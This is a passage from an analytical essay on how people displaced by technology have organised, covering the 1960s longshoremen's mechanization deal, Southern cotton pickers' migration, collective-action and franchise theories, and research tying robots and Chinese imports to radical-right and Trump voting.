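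Russell Long of Louisiana, the committee's chairman, was the son of Huey Long, who had led the Share Our Wealth campaign of the 1930s. During the debates, Russell Long complained, "I can't get anybody to iron my shirts!" Zelleke (2019) cites this remark in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon’s Family Assistance Plan* as evidence that he wanted to protect the South's supply of cheap labour, white as well as Black. Zelleke favours a basic income and is hardly neutral, but Long's record fits her reading. He supported several programmes for the poor, and later championed a tax credit that went only to people with earnings.

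The House passed a second version of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan by 288 votes to 132 in 1971. Nixon then asked Congress to delay it, and the last attempt to save it in the Senate failed in the autumn of 1972 (Alberti and Brown, 2013, *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*). The plan is a precedent for the income guarantees that people now propose in response to AI, but its designers were trying to repair welfare and help the working poor.

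### Cotton pickers and the journey north

By then, machines had transformed the Southern farms where many of the poor had once worked. Nationally, the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The commission called this the most profound displacement of all. Output per hour on farms rose 5.7 percent a year while production rose only 1.4 percent, so agriculture needed fewer people every year.

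In the cotton South, tractors replaced mules and many of the tenants who worked behind them. Planters still needed people to pick the crop until mechanical pickers spread in the 1950s and 1960s. Many of these workers were Black, and Southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and intimidation to keep them from voting. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 percent of Black adults were registered to vote in 1964. Landowners often controlled workers' housing and credit, and the federal law that protected union organising excluded farm labourers. These workers had little ability to press for change, which Hirschman calls voice, and the obvious alternative was to leave, which he calls exit.

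It is harder to say whether machines drove Black workers off the land. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that modern farm technology had "pushed" them off it and had caused rapid migration to the cities. But the migration had begun during the First World War, long before anyone sold a practical cotton picker, and it surged again in the early 1940s, when war industries were hiring. As late as 1950, machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton.

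Picking wages rose steeply during the 1940s, so workers' departures probably encouraged mechanisation at first by making labour more expensive. If machines had displaced the pickers first, wages should have fallen. In the next two decades machines eliminated most of the remaining picking jobs, and many people then had little choice but to leave. However, tractors and federal payments had already forced people off the land before the mechanical picker arrived. From 1933 the payments rewarded landowners for planting less cotton, which led some to evict tenants.

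More than four million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970, and they could generally vote in their new homes. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2023), in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*, examined how this migration affected politics in the North and West. Migrants could have chosen places that were already becoming more liberal, so the study uses a shift-share instrument, which predicts arrivals from where earlier migrants had settled and how many people later left the South. If a tenth of earlier migrants from Mississippi lived in one county and 100,000 more people then left Mississippi, the instrument would predict 10,000 arrivals in that county.

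Where migration was higher, the Democratic vote in congressional elections rose and more people joined civil rights campaigns. Calderon and colleagues found that the change extended to progressive and working-class white voters, possibly because Northern newspapers reported more on Southern lynchings. Members of Congress from outside the South became more likely to promote civil rights laws, though they also divided more sharply by party over race. The method may overstate migration's effect, because early migrants had often settled in industrial cities, whose politics might have changed in the same direction anyway.

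Black migrants who left the South gained political influence a thousand miles away, often years after they moved. Their votes helped to win civil rights, including the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which at last protected Black voters in the South. By then machines were already picking most of the cotton, and the migrants' votes did not win compensation for lost farm work.

### The bargain on the Pacific docks

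Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, were in a much stronger position. On the Pacific coast nearly all of them belonged to one union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU). A strike could close every major port on the coast, and a ship waiting to unload earned nothing.

The longshoremen's union had won rules that slowed work. Longshoremen took apart and restacked cargo that arrived on pallets, and employers usually had to put eight men in a ship's hold where four might have been enough. Keesling (1979) reports in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* that union leaders saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo and feared that the government might impose worse terms. In 1957 they informally decided to let employers buy out the rules.

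The employers and the union signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* on 18 October 1960. Employers gained the right to change methods, use machines and dismiss unnecessary men from a gang, provided they did not overwork the rest. In return, they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income if new methods reduced the available work, and paid for early retirement and for death and disability benefits. Employers could not use higher productivity as a reason to lay off fully registered men. If the union broke the agreement by striking, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

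The protection covered only "fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, not probationary or casual workers, and the guarantee did not apply when trade was slack. The two sides also restricted hiring. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), the number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. Part of the burden therefore fell on people who might have worked on the docks but were never hired.

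Even the protected men received a modest share of the savings. Cargo handled per hour was 40 percent higher in 1966 than in 1960, according to Keesling's figures. At the 1960 rate, the 1966 cargo would have taken another 10.7 million hours, worth about $63 million at 1966 labour costs. Employers were paying the fund $5 million a year. This comparison is rough because longshoremen also received higher wages and changes in the type of cargo explain some of the rise in cargo handled per hour.

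| | 1960 agreement | 1966 agreement | 1972 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' annual payment | $5 million | $6.9 million | Up to $5.2 million |
| Weekly guarantee, fully registered men | 35 hours' pay | None | 36 hours' pay |
| Weekly guarantee, probationary men | None | None | 18 hours' pay |

Trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million left over. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the union voted to distribute most of it in bonuses of $1,200 each. The new agreement dropped the income guarantee and offered up to $13,000 to men who retired.

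Shipping containers then cut hours worked from 26.7 million in 1966 to 19.7 million in 1970, although the ports handled more cargo. Containers also let other workers, mostly members of the Teamsters union, pack goods away from the waterfront. On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen went on strike over guaranteed pay, wages and the right to pack containers. They closed all 56 Pacific ports for the first time in 23 years. The strike lasted 134 days, not counting a long interruption after Nixon obtained a court order in October.

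The settlement brought mixed gains. A chronology from the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) shows that employers had offered fully registered men a 35-hour guarantee before the strike, so the settlement added only one hour. Probationary men gained a guarantee for the first time. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on many containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1974 *Wage Chronology* records that federal wage controllers cut the first-year raise from 72 to 42 cents an hour, and that a judge struck down the container tax in May 1972.

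The longshoremen had made their original bargain while employers still needed their consent to bring in machines. Cotton pickers had no comparable bargaining power with planters, and the telephone operators' bargaining power with AT&T had weakened as automatic exchanges spread. The longshoremen's own power was greatest at the docks and much weaker inland, where other people could pack the containers.

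### Preparing for losses that may come late

The dock agreement also shows one difficulty of planning for technological unemployment. In 1966 the union gave up its income guarantee after several years of plentiful work. Hours then fell by about a quarter in four years, and the men had to strike to get a guarantee back. The Triple Revolution committee had made the opposite mistake of expecting mass unemployment too soon. Its argument for a guaranteed income lost much of its force when jobs became easier to find, although nearly 35 million Americans had been living in poverty in 1963.

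A guarantee that pays out only when people lose work depends less on predicting when job losses will come. If they do not come, most of the money remains unspent, as it did on the docks. Keeping the guarantee in place through good years is harder, because it then seems unnecessary and the workers it covers may prefer cash.

The 1960s are less reassuring about AI itself. Higher demand reduced unemployment because employers still needed people for most of the additional work. The commission expected this to continue for the next decade and deliberately made no forecast beyond that.

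## Theories of when displaced people organise

About 16,000 dockworkers on the Pacific coast got employers to pay for the right to bring in machines. Cotton pickers were far more numerous and lost much more, but nobody compensated them. Several theories try to explain why people don't organise in proportion to their numbers or losses, and the episodes between 1811 and 1972 offer a rough test of each.

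### Why a shared interest is not enough

A legal minimum wage would have helped every handloom weaver, including those who never signed a petition or went to a meeting, so each weaver had a reason to leave the effort to others. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the best-known account of this collective action problem. It argues that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it, unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward to those who take part.

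A hypothetical example shows why group size matters. Suppose one person's effort costs them 5 and raises the group's total income by 100, shared equally. In a group of 10, that person receives 10 and gains 5 overall. In a group of 1,000, they receive 0.1 and lose 4.9, even though the group as a whole would gain 95.

Small groups also do less than would be best for them, and their largest members tend to do more than their share. An employer with half the sales in an industry may pay for a lobbyist even if its competitors contribute nothing. Large groups need some other way to keep their members. Olson thought that unions could rarely survive without some form of compulsory membership, and that big lobbies recruit people mainly through activities other than lobbying.

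Much of the record fits this theory. In Marienthal, the clubs that kept their members offered financial benefits, and the Farmers' Alliances offered trading cooperatives. The American unemployed of the 1930s had little to offer one another, and few of them were active in the unemployed councils. The Swing riots also fit, even though farm labourers were numerous and scattered, because the rioters acted parish by parish, in crowds of a few hundred, and made demands of farmers they worked for.

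The Luddites are harder to explain. Thousands of people joined the attacks in the north although no machine yet threatened their work, and nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on those who broke frames. Altruism seems to have had some practical importance in 1812. Olson accepted that altruistic people might act for a group, but he considered this "usually of no practical importance".

Olson's theory also concerns whether a group acts, not whether it wins. New York's lamplighters were few, worked in one city and went on strike, but their trade still disappeared.

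### Leaving, complaining and waiting

People who dislike what is happening to them can also leave instead of protesting. Albert Hirschman called these two responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their business. He concluded that the customers most likely to complain were also the first to switch, and that the state-funded railway could survive without them. Exit can thus weaken a protest by removing the people who would have led it.

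This helps explain why threshing machines led to fewer riots near manufacturing towns, and why Swedish farm labourers stayed quiet while industrial jobs were growing around them. But exit does not always reduce voice. Black southerners who moved north could vote there, and they used those votes to press for civil rights in the South. The newly electrified Swedish parishes had more jobs and also more strikes. Workers who could find another job risked less by striking, so the job opportunities that discourage revolts against machines may also encourage demands for higher pay.

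The absence of an exit does not guarantee protest either. The people of Marienthal had almost nowhere else to work, but most of them neither left nor protested.

People may also wait because they expect their turn to come. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, compare this to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the drivers still stuck feel better because they expect theirs to move soon. If it never does, they suspect cheating and may cross the line into the other lane. Hirschman and Rothschild argue that people's tolerance of others' economic gains is likewise temporary, and runs out if their own gains don't follow.

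The article cites a February 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas. Nearly half the residents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw no change. Yet most said industrial growth had benefited people like them, usually because friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found jobs.

The tunnel effect can also work in reverse. Someone whose neighbour loses a job is likely to worry about being next, so displacement could alarm many more people than it puts out of work. People who are doing well may be discontented too, if money does not bring them the standing they expected. The manufacturers of Manchester and Birmingham were in this position before 1832, having grown rich in towns that had no MP.

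The theory's weakness is that it does not predict when people will protest. The boom in handloom weaving after 1779 probably calmed the spinners by giving them other work. But British wages then lagged behind output for about sixty years, and unrest broke out in particular years during that time, usually when food was expensive or trade was poor. Fading hope might explain why people were ready to protest by 1812 or 1830, but it does not explain why they had not done so five years earlier.

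### How calm can end suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that revolutions can surprise both rulers and their opponents because people who dislike a government pretend to support it as long as the opposition looks weak. This pretence, which he calls preference falsification, hides how many people are discontented. In September 1977, for example, the CIA judged Iran to be stable and its ruler, the Shah, to be secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would probably survive.

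Kuran agrees with Olson that one person hardly affects the outcome. In Kuran's model, people instead weigh the rewards and punishments they expect from others against the discomfort of hiding what they believe. Protest becomes safer and more rewarding as more people join. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before that person will.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed that a small change in one person's willingness to join can decide whether a riot spreads. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2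 instead, only the first person would riot.

Ten workers who are deciding whether to strike are enough to show the same thing:

| Group | Thresholds | Number who strike |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Nobody in group A strikes, because everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. In group B one worker's threshold has dropped from 1 to 0, and all ten walk out. Everyone in group C is nearly ready to strike, so the group is on average much more willing than group B, but nobody goes first. If a false rumour spread in A or C that one person had already walked out, every worker there would be on strike by the time they discovered the truth.

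Kuran argues that growing anger can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one alone. Something also has to make protest safer or more rewarding, or convince people that others are about to act. He cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence.

The Swing riots fit this account well. Threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years, but the riots spread along the roads within a few months. Aidt and Franck use Kuran's theory to explain why labourers who saw others riot were more willing to riot themselves. The theory fits the calm in the village of Marienthal less well. Fear of being seen does not explain why voters there stayed loyal to the Social Democrats, because the secret ballot let them support the Communists or the Nazis without their neighbours knowing.

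Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so before a strike, groups A and C each look exactly like ten contented workers. Kuran's theory is a good reason not to treat silence as consent, but an observer can't use it to identify which silent groups are close to acting.

### Why rulers might prefer to give up power

A group that does act still has to get something for it. Rulers who give the vote to a poor majority can expect higher taxes, and it would seem cheaper to buy off the protesters. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, answer that the poor would not believe a promise of future transfers. They set out this threat-of-revolution theory as a game between the poor and a rich elite. Each period has three steps:

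1. Chance determines whether the poor are able to revolt. A war or a slump, for example, might create an opening.
2. The elite does nothing, pays transfers, or extends the vote permanently.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds if the opening exists, but it destroys part of the economy.

In a simplified example of the argument, democracy would give the poor 10 a period and revolt would be worth 6. The elite will pay up to 10 while a threat lasts and nothing once it has passed.

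If threats recur in one period in five, the promise of transfers is worth about 2 a period on average. The poor would do better to revolt, and the elite can prevent this only by giving them the vote. The promise is worth about 8 if threats recur in four periods in five, so transfers suffice and the elite keeps its power. It could pay a little less, since transfers of 7.5 in each threatened period average 6 across all periods, which is enough to prevent a revolt.

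| Periods with a threat | Most that transfers can be worth | Value of revolt | What the elite gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 6 | The vote |
| 4 in 5 | 8 | 6 | Transfers averaging 6 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 0.5 | Transfers averaging 0.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 0 | Nothing |

The lower rows show what happens if revolt becomes almost worthless, perhaps because the elite can defend itself more easily. Small, occasional payments are then enough to prevent it, and if revolt is worth nothing, the elite has no reason to give anything. This is the part of the theory that would matter most if AI reduced workers' leverage, but it applies to people who do not yet have the vote. The model assumes that a democracy, once established, is permanent.

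These numbers illustrate the reasoning but not the exact conditions, and they leave out some of the full model, which gives extra weight to the near future, when the transfer is certain. If each period counted nine-tenths as much as the one before, the promise would be worth 2.8 instead of 2, still well short of 6. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that revision.

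The problem of broken promises was real. Farmers who agreed to higher wages in 1830 often went back on their word once the crowds had gone, whereas the Pacific longshoremen had a signed contract and a fund. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the poor act together, which Olson thought needed explaining. They justify the assumption by arguing that rebels could exclude anyone who stayed at home from the spoils.

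The model's most surprising prediction is that people who pose a constant threat are less likely to get the vote. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, tested this on Russia in the 1860s, when Tsar Alexander II created local assemblies with power to levy taxes. As the model implies, peasants received less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often in the previous decade. But the redistribution that followed did not fit the idea that the Tsar had granted representation as a commitment to redistribute.

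Acemoglu and Robinson see the same pattern in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and introduced social insurance, whereas Britain and France extended the vote. The comparison is awkward because most German men could already vote in Reichstag elections, though the Reichstag could not choose the government.

Britain in 1832 is also hard to fit to the model. The Reform Act did not enfranchise the labourers who had rioted, and the new Parliament soon made poor relief harsher. In the model, giving the vote to a group too small to form a majority does not work as a commitment to the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform, but that would be a different bargain, in which the rioters get nothing.

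The Reform Act of 1867 is a better example. It followed riots in London's Hyde Park in July 1866, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and made workers the majority of voters in the towns. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But state pensions and unemployment insurance came only between 1906 and 1914. More recent research by some of the same economists weakens the general claim. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found that democracy has no uniform effect on inequality and sometimes increases it.

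### Other explanations for the wider vote

Politicians may extend the vote to help their own party. In 1866 Conservatives and right-wing Liberals defeated a Liberal reform bill. The Conservatives then took office without a majority, and Benjamin Disraeli steered a more radical bill through the Commons, possibly hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson object that his party lost the next election, and that the electorate grew by 145 percent in the boroughs but by only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. In their view both parties thought reform was inevitable and competed over its terms. That seems right about 1867, but party advantage still had a large influence on who got the vote, since Disraeli limited the number of seats the counties lost.

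Another explanation is that a government that asks millions of men to fight may have to give them political rights in return. Acemoglu and Robinson instead treat war as a cause of unrest, as in Germany, where military defeat in 1918 brought the country close to revolution. Sweden's experience supports their reading. It stayed out of the First World War and had no returning soldiers to reward, yet its Conservatives gave way on voting rights in November 1918, alarmed by workers' protests at home and by events in Russia and Germany. Either explanation could account for Britain's decision to give almost all men the vote that same year.

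Rulers might also respond to public opinion. A petition takes effort to organise, so politicians can learn from it how strongly people feel as well as what they want. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced the Commons vote of March 1831 at least as much as violence did. A broader version of this argument is that the spread of Enlightenment ideas led to democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson object that educated Swedes and Germans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for a century before their countries became democracies. They do accept that changing values explain much of women's suffrage, which did not threaten to move income from rich to poor.

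The strongest evidence for the threat theory comes from revolutions abroad, which could frighten rulers whose own subjects had not yet rebelled. In March 1848 the king of Denmark offered his people a constitution days after fighting in Vienna and Berlin. Aidt, Leon and colleagues found in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that a revolution in Europe between 1820 and 1938 raised the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries by 75 percent, enough to turn a 10 percent chance of reform into about 16 percent. They also estimate that riots caused by drought in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007 raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

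A foreign revolution can also inspire reformers, so the European result does not separate the effect of fear from that of inspiration. Aidt and colleagues quote the economist Roger Congleton's objection that no country had a large revolt before every one of its reforms, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. Fear seems to have been a frequent cause of wider voting rights, but seldom the only one. The people rulers feared were not necessarily displaced workers, and neither the Danish crowds of 1848 nor the Swedish workers of 1918 were mainly protesting against machines.

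### Eight groups compared

The theories suggest seven conditions that might influence whether displaced people organise and what they get. The entries below are judgements, and a few are uncertain.

| Group | Speed of loss | Concentration | Other work | Organisation | Leverage | Allies | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–17 | Varied by trade | High | Scarce in 1812 | Secret | Some, by breaking machines | Neighbours, some small employers | Few | Raids, brief gains |
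| Handloom weavers, 1806–48 | Slow | Regional | Little | Reform campaigns, Chartism | Low by 1839 | Radicals | Almost none | Petitions, no relief |
| English farm labourers, 1830 | Slow, then bad harvests | Low | Little, except near towns | None lasting | Some, by fire and machine-breaking | Few | None | Riots, brief gains |
| American crop farmers, 1880–1900 | About 20 years | Regional | Unclear | Strong | Votes | Democrats in 1896 | Most | New party, laws much later |
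| Telephone operators, 1920–40 | Fast in each city | High | Good for newcomers | Some unions | Lost to new exchanges | Unclear | Yes | Little protest |
| Marienthal workers, 1929–32 | Sudden | Very high | Almost none | Strong, then weaker | None | Social Democrats | Yes | Resignation |
| Southern cotton pickers, 1950–70 | About 20 years | Low | Northern cities | Weak | Low | Civil rights movement | Mostly blocked | Migration |
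| Pacific longshoremen, 1958–72 | Gradual, then fast | High | Unclear | One strong union | High on the docks | Few | Yes | Paid to accept machines |

Of these conditions, leverage recurs most clearly. Every group that won something could harm someone's interests by striking, voting, setting fires or breaking machines. Marienthal is the most instructive contrast, because its workers seemed to meet most of the other conditions for organising but had no work left to withhold.

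The next factor is organisation, which mattered more for negotiating a settlement than for starting unrest. English farm labourers started theirs without any lasting organisation. People who could find other work usually did not protest. Voting rights seem to have affected the form of protest more than its likelihood, since few people in the groups that broke machines could vote. The speed of displacement explains little, since the weavers' slow decline contributed to a mass movement and the sudden factory closure in Marienthal did not.

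None of this is a statistical test. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and there are only eight groups. Three of the groups lived in England within the same forty years, and two, the American farmers and the Marienthal workers, did not lose their livelihoods to a machine that took over their tasks. A single further case can change the conclusions. The lamplighters, for example, also had leverage, but it won them no lasting protection.

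## Robots, imports and voting since 1990

Industrial robots are programmable machines that can weld, assemble or pack without an operator. The International Federation of Robotics has counted them by country and industry since the early 1990s, so researchers can compare the counts with election results in thousands of places, including those where nothing dramatic happened.

Robots probably eliminated fairly few jobs in Western Europe. In *We Were the Robots*, a working paper on fourteen countries there, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) calculate that the average region gained 7.6 robots a year per 100,000 workers. They cite an estimate for the United States that each extra robot reduced local employment by about six workers. If European robots had the same effect, the average region would have lost about 46 jobs a year per 100,000 workers, or roughly 1 percent of employment over two decades.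 In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots, but young people starting work found fewer openings in manufacturing.

### How researchers link robots with votes

The robot counts have no regional breakdown, so researchers estimate each region's exposure from its past mix of industries. Suppose that car makers added 10 robots per thousand workers and every other industry added 0.1. A region with 20% of its workers in car making would have an exposure of 2.08 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1), and a region with 2% would have about 0.3.

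Comparing these scores directly with votes could understate the robots' political effect, because firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may also favor mainstream parties more in good times. Anelli and colleagues therefore use robot purchases by the same industries in other countries as an instrument, assuming that these purchases affect a region's votes only through its own robots.

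The instrument corrects only half of the formula, because it replaces the robot purchases but keeps each region's old mix of industries. If car-making regions across Europe were moving to the right for some other reason, such as the decline of their trade unions, that shift would appear in the results as an effect of robots.

### The radical right in Western Europe

The working paper covers 83 national elections between 1993 and 2016 and compares regions of the same country in the same election. Radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote where exposure was one standard deviation higher, a substantial difference given their average share of 5.7 percent. Without the instrument, the estimate is a little under one percentage point.

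Robots help some people in a town and harm others, and regional averages can hide these differences. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore studied individual voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not judge vulnerability by people's current jobs, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear safe from automation.

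Instead, they estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread. For example, a man's age, education and region might have given him an even chance of being an assembler or a nurse in the early 1990s. If the risk of automation is 0.9 for assemblers and 0.1 for nurses, his vulnerability is 0.5. Multiplying this by the growth in his country's robot stock, say 20 percent, gives an exposure of 0.1.

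People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked. Average support in the sample was about 5 percent.

This figure is weaker evidence of causation than the regional one. Everyone in a country faces the same national growth in robots at a given election, so their scores differ only because of age, sex, education and region. Men with little education might prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, and using foreign robot purchases does not rule that out. This part of the working paper does not control separately for age, sex and education, because the score already contains them. Adding controls for occupational class, values and views on gay rights reduces the estimated effect by about a quarter. The 2021 article reports that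 its result also holds after controlling for nativism, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status. Robots very probably helped the radical right, but some of the 3.5 points may be an effect of education.

Parties that promised redistribution gained much less. In the working paper, exposure reduced votes for the pro-trade left and the liberal right. The later article found that the radical left gained, but significantly less than the radical right, as Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Piero Stanig told Dolan he suspected that the decline of unions was partly responsible, because unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. His team was still collecting data to test this.

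### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compares 3,108 American counties. It measures how much each area's exposure to robots rose between 2011 and 2015, and how much better Trump did in 2016 than Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, did in 2012. In an ordinary regression with full controls that compares only counties in the same state, each extra robot per thousand workers is associated with Trump doing 0.5 percentage points better relative to Romney. The paper's preferred estimate is 1.3 points.

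Frey and colleagues got the higher figure using an instrument that combined what each area made in 1980 with American robot purchases. This assumes that, after controls, an area's 1980 industries affected its swing to Trump only through robots. That is a strong assumption for places that used to make cars or steel, because the controls include manufacturing employment and Chinese imports but probably not everything that happened there in 35 years. They also tried an instrument based on robots in ten European countries. With full controls, it hardly predicted American exposure to robots, and the estimate of 6.8 points had a margin of error almost twice its size.

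They then concluded that Hillary Clinton would have become president if robots had barely spread. Rescaling their results shows how much this conclusion depends on the choice of estimate. The table gives Trump's lead in percentage points, which is negative where Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | 95% less exposure, preferred estimate | 95% less exposure, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
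| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 needed) | 306 | 260 | 290 |

Clinton needed Pennsylvania, and on the preferred estimate of 1.31 she would have won it by a hundredth of a percentage point. With an estimate of 1.28, Trump would still have won the election. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.1, so even if the method is sound, the conclusion that Clinton would have won is about as likely to be wrong as right.

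The calculation also leaves out automation's nationwide effects, such as any changes in what candidates promised or who won the nomination. There is fairly good evidence that robots moved some votes towards Trump, but much weaker evidence that they decided the election.

### Chinese imports and the question of blame

Imports from China displaced American factory workers in the same years, and their effect is easier to measure. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. Productivity growth and reform within China drove the boom, so its timing had little to do with local events in the United States. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) isolated the part of import growth that came from China's greater capacity to export, and weighted it by each area's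 mix of industries.

Autor and colleagues estimate that the Republican presidential vote share rose about one percentage point more between 2000 and 2016 in counties at the 75th percentile of import exposure than in counties at the 25th. The same comparison for robots, over only four years, gives a difference of about 0.9 points in Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate and 0.4 in their ordinary regression. The import result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

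In an earlier note, they calculated that halving the growth in Chinese imports would also have given Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to Clinton. They describe this scenario as restrictive because it assumes that imports affected the election only through local votes. Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so almost any factor that gained him a percentage point there could be said to have elected him.

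Similar job losses can help different parties, depending on who the voters are and what the parties offer. Districts exposed to import competition became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. But where white non-Hispanic residents were in the minority, exposure raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way increases the risk of a chance finding. They also mention research in which exposure to trade with China seemed to hurt Republican candidates in the presidential elections of 1992 to 2008.

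Trade is easier to blame politically than automation. Imports come from a foreign country, a government agreed to admit them, and a later government can impose a tariff. A robot usually belongs to a local firm that is doing well, and its remaining workers may depend on it. In the 2016 campaign, candidates of both parties blamed China for America's economic problems, while Trump barely mentioned technology.

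In a 2014 survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 35 percent of Americans who were out of work but able to work said technology replacing jobs was one reason they were unemployed, slightly more than the 32 percent who mentioned jobs going overseas. But people who resent automation may still support action against foreigners. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which workers to lay off. They chose more immigrants when the layoffs were due to new labour-saving technology than when they were due to a general restructuring.

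Italo Colantone, also at Bocconi, sees one advantage of automation over import competition. Imports ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be successful and could pay for redistribution. But the parties that gained most from automation in Western Europe did not generally campaign for redistribution.

### Workers who fear decline and workers who drop out

The people who move to the radical right are often not those who have lost most. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied semi-skilled workers in routine jobs, such as machine operators and clerks. He used surveys that followed the same people over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland to see how their votes changed when their jobs did. Support for the populist right grew among workers who still had routine jobs and feared decline, while those who dropped out of such work tended to stop voting.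 In an earlier version of the study, Kurer reported that support for right-wing populists faded once people left routine work, whether for something better or worse.

*Dualization and electoral realignment* describes a similar division in Western Europe. Unemployment and insecure contracts are most common among service workers, who mostly don't vote. Manufacturing workers, who have more secure jobs but fear falling behind, have driven the rise of right-wing populism.

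This does not fit easily with other research. In *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, Jacobs and Kayser (2025) review the field and say that perhaps its most consistent finding about hardship is that unemployed people are especially likely to vote for right-wing populists. Both could be true if many unemployed people don't vote and those who do are unusually angry. Studies also differ in whether they count abstainers, and one that looks only at voters would miss the withdrawal that Kurer describes.

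Voters' position relative to others seems to matter more than hardship itself. Someone whose pay rises by 1 percent while everyone else's rises by 3 percent loses rank without becoming poorer. *Who Is Left Behind?* finds that losing rank is associated with voting for the radical right, and distinguishes this from a worsening of people's finances.

Jacobs and Kayser used surveys from 11 European countries between 2002 and 2020 to test whether people with lower-status occupations than their parents were more likely to support the far right. It is difficult to separate the effect of moving down from the effects of the parents' occupation and the person's own. Suppose that 4 percent of managers' children who became managers vote for the far right, and 12 percent of labourers' children who became labourers. Among managers' children who became labourers, the expected share might be halfway between,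 at 8 percent. If 11 percent of them vote for the far right, the extra three points are the effect of moving down.

These percentages are invented, but the real data showed the same pattern. Moving down predicted more support for the far right, while moving up made little difference. People who had moved down were also more hostile to the political system and more worried about the economic effects of immigration, but only slightly more hostile to immigrants themselves. In Germany, Kurer and van Staalduinen found that people who fell short of the status they could have expected from their childhood were more likely to abstain or to vote for radical parties.

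Neither study measured technology, and people can end up below their parents for many reasons. Part of the cause is that earlier generations did so well that their children were more likely to end up below them. The results still make Kurer's explanation more plausible. They also suggest that a wave of layoffs could produce less protest voting than a long period in which people keep their jobs but expect to lose them, because some laid-off workers would stop voting.

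### Workers who gain from technology

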